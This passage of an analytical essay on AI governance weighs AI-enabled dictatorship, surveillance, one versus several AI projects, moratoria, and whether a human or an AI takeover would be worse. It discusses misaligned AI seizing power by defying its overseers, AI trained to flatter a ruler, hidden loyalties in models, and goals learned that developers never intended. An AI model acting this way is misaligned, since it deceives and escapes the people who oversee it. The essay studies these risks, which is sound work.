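Error correction does not help if the original values were wrong or confused. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) argues that human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so copying one person's goals into an AGI would probably not produce anything coherent. It also predicts that any serious AGI will modify itself, including its goals, as it learns. It proposes "metagoals" to keep such changes gradual or prevent them. If metagoals worked for benevolent goals, a dictator could presumably use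 them too.

Fresh copies of a mind avoid value drift, but they depend on whoever briefs them. A copy of a ruler made in 2040 would understand little about the world of 2540, and the AI systems explaining it could influence the copy's decisions by choosing what to mention. The institution could consult several copies and give each a different briefing, but it would still need a way to settle their disagreements. Policy could therefore change even if the ruler's values were stored perfectly.

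A rigid regime might also cope badly with change. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, a new dictatorship would face the resulting surprises in its first ten years. It would be most vulnerable then, because it would not yet have removed its rivals or finished replacing the people it relied on.

Researchers sympathetic to the idea of lock-in have acknowledged its weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, which predates the 2022 report. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to the common objection that the effects of our actions now will wash out over time. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill names several developments that might keep those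 effects from washing out, including AGI-enforced institutions, the first immortal beings and the settlement of space. He is not very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would not rule forever, because it would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But a dictatorship that lasted only a thousand years would still be a disaster, and it would need far less perfect technology than one that lasted a million.

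### What surveillance has done so far

The best evidence that AI already helps an autocracy comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial-recognition technology, and whether buying it reduces later unrest. The study covers 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

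Places with more unrest have more reason to buy cameras, so simply comparing places would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used changes in the weather, which affect whether people gather outdoors but have little to do with what the police want to buy. They found that unrest led to more purchases of facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* reports that the cycle also boosts innovation. An autocracy that buys AI to control its people may therefore end up with a stronger AI industry.

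This is good evidence that AI can weaken one cause of regime collapse, but local protests in China rarely threaten the national government. The study's data also predate chatbots and AI agents. In November 2022, protests against covid lockdowns spread to many Chinese cities despite all the cameras, and the government abandoned its zero-covid policy soon afterwards. The regime survived, and Chinese leaders may have learned that surveillance has limits and that timely concessions work.

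More recent work covers more uses of AI. Feldstein and Joshi found in 2026 that AI speeds up repression but also helps activists, and Nagawa's 2026 study extends the concern about surveillance from protesters to civil servants. Neither measures how long regimes last, and an effect of AI on regime survival would take years to detect. If there were 60 autocracies, each with a 5 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, and AI halved that chance, we would expect seven or eight collapses over five years instead of 15. A gap of that size could still be partly due to chance.

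### What dictators don't know

Autocrats have trouble finding out what people think of them because citizens who fear punishment praise the government in public whatever they believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, explains that it keeps a regime stable while nobody knows how many others are unhappy, but once some people speak out, support for the opposition can snowball and bring the regime down. This is why revolutions come as a surprise even though they look inevitable afterwards.

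Officials make the problem worse by reporting what their superiors want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the harvest while people were starving. An AI trained on their reports would have predicted plenty of food.

AI could reduce this problem by studying what people do instead of what they say. Searches, purchases and private messages may reveal anger that surveys would miss. But people change their behaviour when they learn what the authorities watch, and the police records used to train a system mostly contain dissidents the police already knew how to find. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for private use, which would avoid the effects of censorship on foreign news and history but do less to correct false information about the ruler's own population.

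Even an accurate AI system would have trouble identifying a regime's enemies if they were rare. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of 100 million are plotting against the regime, and an AI correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people, so roughly 99 percent of those it flags will be innocent. A democracy could not act on such a list, but a dictator might not mind the errors, and AI could make it affordable to investigate everyone flagged. Arresting them all, however, would turn many loyal families against the regime.

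The ruler must also trust the AI. Gunitsky's point that engineers could decide which threats a dictator hears about applies equally to the AI systems themselves. A ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news will probably also train AI to give pleasing answers, and it could then produce more sophisticated flattery than any minister. Several independent systems could check each other, but a ruler who cannot judge their work would have trouble deciding which to believe when their answers differed.

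This problem is a reason to doubt that AI would make a dictator all-knowing, but AI could still prolong the dictatorship. Autocrats have always been badly informed, and many have still ruled for decades. A regime with loyal automated forces could also survive more mistakes. Discovering too late that everyone hates the government is much less dangerous when they cannot overthrow it, although misjudging a foreign enemy could still be fatal.

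### Would the same tools lock in a democracy?

Many of these tools could also make democracy last longer. Military AI that refused illegal orders would make a coup harder, and AI could detect attempts to rig an election. Democracies have less need to solve succession, because elections already provide a peaceful way to replace leaders. They also don't need the next generation to believe what the last one believed.

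An AI that enforced a constitution perfectly could preserve harmful rules as well as good ones, because people could no longer quietly ignore or overthrow them. The American constitution, for example, originally forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Perfect enforcement sounds attractive for Germany's present constitution, which permanently protects democracy and human dignity from amendment, but people who write a constitution cannot always tell which of its rules are harmful.

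Locking in procedures, such as regular elections and freedom of speech, would be safer than locking in particular policies. But procedures also depend on who takes part in them. Geddes and colleagues classify South Africa before 1994 as an oligarchy because its elections were competitive but excluded most of the population. An AI that protected those elections would have protected apartheid. Voters today could likewise exclude future people or digital minds, intentionally or not.

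Keeping options open might require a powerful authority. MacAskill wants to stop any one culture from entrenching itself, but Hanson complains that he would do this by creating a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could be useful if it gave people time to think, but someone would have to make sure it ended.

Even if AI stabilised both democracies and autocracies, it might not do so equally. Suppose that each year 1 percent of democracies become autocracies and 3 percent of autocracies become democracies. In the long run, a quarter of countries will be autocracies, because equal numbers then move in each direction. If AI made both changes ten times rarer, the long-run share would stay at a quarter. But if AI cut the first rate to 0.5 percent and the second to 0.1 percent, the share of autocracies would eventually rise to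 83 percent.

AI could make authoritarian rule last longer by weakening many of the forces that have ended autocracies, such as disobedient soldiers and mass protest. Designing AI to obey the law instead of whoever is in office would help established democracies most, because in an autocracy the ruler usually decides what the law is.

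## How do the arrangements compare when judged by the same tests?

A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. For example, having several independent AI projects makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but each extra project is another place where a serious accident could happen. An arrangement can therefore look good to someone worried about dictatorship and bad to someone worried about war, so a fair comparison has to apply the same tests to every arrangement.

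### Five arrangements and six tests

Most proposals resemble one of five arrangements: an AI project run by one government, a private company far ahead of its competitors, a coalition of democracies (as in the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal), several rival powers, or a global halt to the most dangerous AI work. Any of them could end in loss of control to AI, war between great powers, misuse of AI to cause mass harm, or abuse of power by whoever is in charge. It also matters whether people could correct mistakes later, and whether the arrangement is legitimate, meaning that the people living under it had a fair say in setting it up.

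| | Loss of control | War | Misuse | Abuse of power | Correcting mistakes | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One national project** | Poor* | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| **One company** | Poor* | Mixed | Mixed | Poor* | Mixed | Poor |
| **Democratic coalition** | Mixed* | Mixed* | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| **Several rival powers** | Poor* | Poor* | Poor* | Mixed* | Mixed | Mixed |
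| **Global halt** | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Good* | Good |

"Good" means the arrangement does well on the test, and an asterisk marks the ratings that authors dispute most. The ratings are judgements that assume the arrangement is in place and its members follow the rules.

Much of the disagreement about loss of control is about alignment. Barnett and Scher think it hardly matters whether the United States or China wins a race to superintelligence, because the winner's system would probably be misaligned and kill everyone. They would presumably rate a coalition "Poor" as well. Forethought hopes that a coalition with a large lead could pause for a few months at dangerous moments. A few months would help a lot if alignment needs a final round of testing, but very little if it needs decades of research. Rival powers also risk the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues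 describe, which could happen even if every system were aligned. People who favour many AIs reply that the systems could keep each other in check.

Forethought argues for a coalition only tentatively. It worries that bureaucracy could cause the coalition to fall behind or to make mistakes that let AI take over, and that excluding China could lead to a race or a war.

Forethought expects a company that became a de facto world government to turn into an autocracy quite easily. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the board. However, nonplus gives company leaders only about an 8 percent chance of ending up in control of the future. The two views are compatible because a company could be a very bad ruler and still be unlikely to gain power while its government is strong enough to stop it.

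Authors disagree about the risk of misuse under rival powers because they disagree about how well defences would work. Buterin hopes that better vaccines and secure software can make wide access to AI safe. Barnett and Scher expect defences to fail often, especially against biological weapons, so they are pessimistic about any stable world with many AI powers.

The global halt has the best ratings, but the ratings don't measure whether countries would agree to it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if nothing changes or if an attempted arrangement fails. Suppose also that a halt would cut the risk to 2 percent but has a 25 percent chance of succeeding, while a coalition would cut it to 10 percent and has a 60 percent chance. Attempting the halt then gives an overall risk of 15.5 percent, and attempting the coalition gives 14 percent. If the halt's chance of success rose to 40 percent,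 its overall risk would fall to 12.8 percent, and it would be the better choice. Barnett and Scher list political and technical feasibility first among their assumptions that readers may reject.

### How alignment and time change the ranking

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, compare three broad plans under different assumptions:

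- **Cooperative Development.** Governments regulate several developers, and the responsible ones use their lead to build defences before dangerous AI spreads.
- **Strategic Advantage.** The United States, perhaps with a few allies, takes over its AI labs and tries to build aligned AI before anyone else.
- **Global Moratorium.** Countries jointly stop or greatly slow the most advanced AI work, for example by limiting the computing power that developers may use for training.

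They rank the plans by how hard alignment is and by how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment is "easy" if current methods are enough, "moderate" if experimental methods would work, and "hard" if it requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

| | Less than 5 years away | 5 to 20 years away | More than 20 years away |
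|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | Strategic Advantage, or a Moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Moderate alignment** | Strategic Advantage or a Moratorium | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| **Hard alignment** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperative Development needs time, because regulators have to learn, and hospitals, companies and governments have to adopt the new defences. SammyDMartin and colleagues treat it as the default where it can work, since it concentrates power least. Strategic Advantage looks better when there is too little time for this but alignment is still achievable, because one well-guarded project could keep dangerous AI from spreading before society is ready. If alignment is hard, nobody can control what they build, so racing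 is pointless and only a moratorium helps. The exception is when AI is decades away, because researchers might find a safer approach in that time and stopping early would sacrifice benefits for little gain.

The ranking is a judgement and was not calculated from data. It also rests on the assumptions that all three plans are feasible and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a world war should still rank it low, though not as low in the boxes that favour it. In a separate judgement of feasibility, Cooperative Development comes first and a moratorium last.

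The table also treats the time available as fixed, although the plans themselves affect it. A country could choose Strategic Advantage because it expected advanced AI within ten years, then get it in five by racing. A successful moratorium could delay it long enough for Cooperative Development to become the better plan.

Progress in 2026 makes the left-hand column the most relevant. Existing policies mostly resemble Cooperative Development, which is not the preferred plan anywhere in that column. This is uncomfortable for people who favour gradual regulation, but they could answer that its exclusion rests on the expectation that countries will race or break agreements, which could change if countries had better ways to check each other's AI projects.

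### How easily can one plan turn into another?

If we don't know how hard alignment is, we should place more value on plans we can change later. Cooperative Development is the easiest to change, because governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium, or take over the labs if cooperation fails. Strategic Advantage is much harder to abandon, because the race destroys the trust that an agreement would need.

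A moratorium could lead back to Cooperative Development, but only if countries also limited chip production or lifted the restrictions gradually. If they stopped AI research while chip production continued to grow, developers could use a huge stock of hardware as soon as the moratorium ended. The amount of new computing capacity being added has recently been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years.

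A failed moratorium could be worse than no moratorium. SammyDMartin and colleagues point out that if it slowed only the most careful developers, it would shrink the lead that the other two plans depend on.

Barnett and Scher also want a national project to be able to change course, and suggest deciding in advance which warning signs would show that its strategy was too dangerous. One sign could be that developers cannot stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, because they would then probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. If the project stopped, it would have to persuade foreign projects to stop as well. This would be difficult for a government that had justified the project as a race against China, even if stopping were in its interest.

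Slowing AI research may set the United States back less than politicians think. In October 2026, Forethought argued that the country could slow down and keep its lead because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than being a few months ahead. Unlike a lead in months, which shrinks every day the United States waits, this advantage shrinks only if China acquires more chips.

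### One project or several?

Choosing between one project and several means weighing the risk of accidents against the risk of tyranny. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western projects would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can also race, and governments could use regulation to restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

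The effect of a single Western project on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips could speed up the project and give it a longer lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more serious attacks.

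The effect of a single Western project on power is clearer. With no Western competitor, hardly anyone outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose a hidden loyalty in its AI. The project could spread access by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but it could reverse this policy once it was powerful, whereas a company in a competitive market loses customers if it refuses to sell its best models. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but warns against confidence either way. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

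This trade-off can be close, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each project has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With n projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 14 percent for five projects. A single project has the same 3 percent risk, plus a 10 percent chance of leading to tyranny if it avoids a catastrophe. Its total risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.90, or about 13 percent. That makes it slightly safer than five projects but less safe than four, which have a total risk of about 11.5 percent.

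In general, if each project has a probability p of catastrophe and a single project has an additional probability t of tyranny, several projects are safer when (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 1 − t. This assumes that several projects carry no risk of tyranny. If four projects together had a 3 percent risk of tyranny, their total risk would rise to about 14 percent, and the single project would be safer again.

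In practice, the projects may share flaws, and racing could make each of them more dangerous. The table shows what happens if two-thirds of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw that would make them all fail, and what happens if racing doubles the risk.

| Risk for each project | Four projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, independent | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| 3%, two-thirds of it shared | 5.9% | 6.9% |
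| 6%, independent | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| 6%, two-thirds of it shared | 11.8% | 13.6% |

The single project's risk is 12.7 percent. Shared flaws strengthen the case for several projects, because if all of them would fail for the same reason, merging them would not remove that risk, and having several adds little danger. Shared flaws also make it less likely that a safe AI will be available to stop a dangerous one, but these numbers do not include that possibility.

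The result is very sensitive to racing. If competition raised each project's risk from 3 to just 3.4 percent, four independent projects would become more dangerous than one. But the single project might also be racing against China. If that doubled its risk of catastrophe to 6 percent, its total risk would be 15.4 percent. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so we cannot settle the question by counting projects.

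These totals also weight tyranny and catastrophe equally. If tyranny were half as bad as catastrophe, the single project's expected harm would equal that of a 7.9 percent chance of catastrophe, well below the figure for four independent projects. If tyranny were twice as bad, it would equal that of a 22.4 percent chance.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards the view that rule by a human dictator would be worse than rule by a misaligned AI, contrary to what most people assume. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, which still benefit people in everyday life, whereas developers can watch an AI closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than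 the average person does.

However, neither the average AI nor the average person seizes power. Suppose we score values, with higher numbers being better. An AI has an 80 percent chance of scoring 8 and a 20 percent chance of scoring −8, while a person has the same chances of scoring 3 or −3. The AI's possible scores are further apart because we know little about what values it will end up with. The AI is better on average, scoring 4.8 against the person's 1.8. But if only those with negative scores seize power, an AI that does so scores −8 and a person who does so scores −3.

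Davidson accepts that this makes an AI takeover look worse but thinks the effect is moderate, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its willingness to break rules and defy its overseers than on its ultimate goals. An AI could have fairly good goals and pursue them in a way nobody had authorised. In the example, if half of the AIs that seized power scored 8 and half scored −8, their average would be 0, still better than the human dictator's −3.

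People who try to take over the world are also probably not typical. They may be unusually ruthless, and some may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. A dictator might become kinder once nobody could threaten them. But a human ruler might make enormous mistakes that a superintelligent AI would avoid, unless the ruler took the AI's advice.

Davidson's main doubt about this argument concerns training. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward finishing the work but not kindness. An AI with a strong drive to complete projects efficiently might use the future for things that have almost no value to people, even if it isn't cruel.

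In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter thinks the argument works if alignment is easy but fails if it is hard, because difficult alignment would make an AI takeover more likely and the values of the AI that took over worse. Another points out that AI systems often learn goals their developers did not intend, such as a system meant to identify tumours that learned to identify rulers. As systems become more complex, people may find such goals harder to recognise.

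The risk of extinction is another reason to fear AI more than a human dictator. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, including power over others, requires other people. A defender of Davidson's view replied that past conquerors kept people alive partly because they needed them, and that a dictator with advanced AI might replace nearly everyone. The objector answered that even a terrible dictatorship leaves some hope of recovery as long as people survive.

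That answer is convincing for ordinary dictatorships but less so for one that AI could preserve for a very long time. The possibility of extinction still seems a good reason to consider an AI takeover worse, especially if alignment is hard. But Davidson's argument shows that human control is not enough for a good outcome.

### How many people should hold power?

Even a well-meaning dictator could waste most of the future by having the wrong values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should share power for the future to go as well as possible, leaving aside fairness.

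The paper's main model is an auction that divides up the resources of space after an intelligence explosion. Most people want only a good life in and around our galaxy, so distant resources are cheap. A few people, called bodhisattvas, would devote nearly everything they own to the right values. A few rivals want the same resources for incompatible purposes. The future's value is the bodhisattvas' share of the resources that these two groups buy.

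If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a small ruling group will probably include neither, and most of the possible value will be lost. Larger groups are more likely to include a bodhisattva, but also a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything if they could. The table gives the average share of possible value achieved, with and without one destroyer per 100,000 people.

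| People who share power | No destroyers | One destroyer per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Moral diversity could also help people fund projects that everyone values a little. If each person valued a shared project a thousandth as much as their own favourite, a deal to fund it together would benefit them only if more than 1,000 people took part. Diversity might improve people's values too, because a ruler with equals has to listen to people who disagree, while a lone dictator might hear only from flatterers. Most of this benefit probably comes from the first 10 to 100 people.

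Combining these considerations, Forethought suggests that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and one million, but this depends heavily on guesses. The bodhisattvas' share of the population could plausibly be anywhere from one in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that those in power differ as much as people chosen at random, whereas the leaders of a coup would probably resemble each other. Having more people in power can also make agreement harder and conflict more likely. The author's best guess for the ideal number is higher after accounting for fairness and the other factors the model omits.

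The destroyers matter only if one person can do enormous damage alone, which Forethought considers somewhat unlikely. Political institutions can also reduce this risk from diversity. In a democracy, millions of people with different values can share power over decisions without each controlling a superintelligence that could destroy the world. But if a coalition represents 760 million people and a handful of similar officials make all the important decisions, its moral diversity is much closer to that of a small group.

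### A good order can be dangerous to create

Arrangements also differ in how dangerous they are to set up. Suppose a world of rival powers has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Replacing it with a single authority would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, perhaps through war, but would cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent afterwards. Over ten years, the total risk would be about 10 percent with rival powers and 21 percent with a single authority, including the risk of the transition. Over a century, the totals would be 63 percent and 28 percent. The single authority would be safer over any period longer than about 25 years.

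Someone who cares about the long term may still have reason to delay creating the single authority. If waiting ten years would halve the danger of creating it, the total risk over the century would fall from 28 to 26 percent. Waiting would raise the total risk if creating the authority remained just as dangerous, or if an intelligence explosion concentrated most of the danger of rivalry in those ten years.

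A project that looks likely to become a world government is most dangerous while others can still stop it. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal its models, bomb its data centres or cut corners on safety to catch up. Compensating these countries would therefore make the project safer as well as fairer.

A global halt could be a very good way to get through a dangerous decade, but as a permanent order it would deny people most of AI's benefits and keep the world's computing power under the control of a powerful inspectorate. Barnett and Scher describe a halt as an incomplete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to resume AI development. Building the ability to halt commits governments to much less than halting does, and would be useful under any of the other arrangements.

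Temporary arrangements could also let people use advanced AI to help design a permanent one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that an early lock-in could make it impossible for later generations to create a mostly great future. How a temporary authority ends therefore deserves as much attention as its powers. An authority that lasts until its members vote to abolish it can survive by preventing the vote. To avoid this, its data centres could be designed to stop working unless enough countries keep renewing their permission, so that it has to keep persuading them it is still needed.
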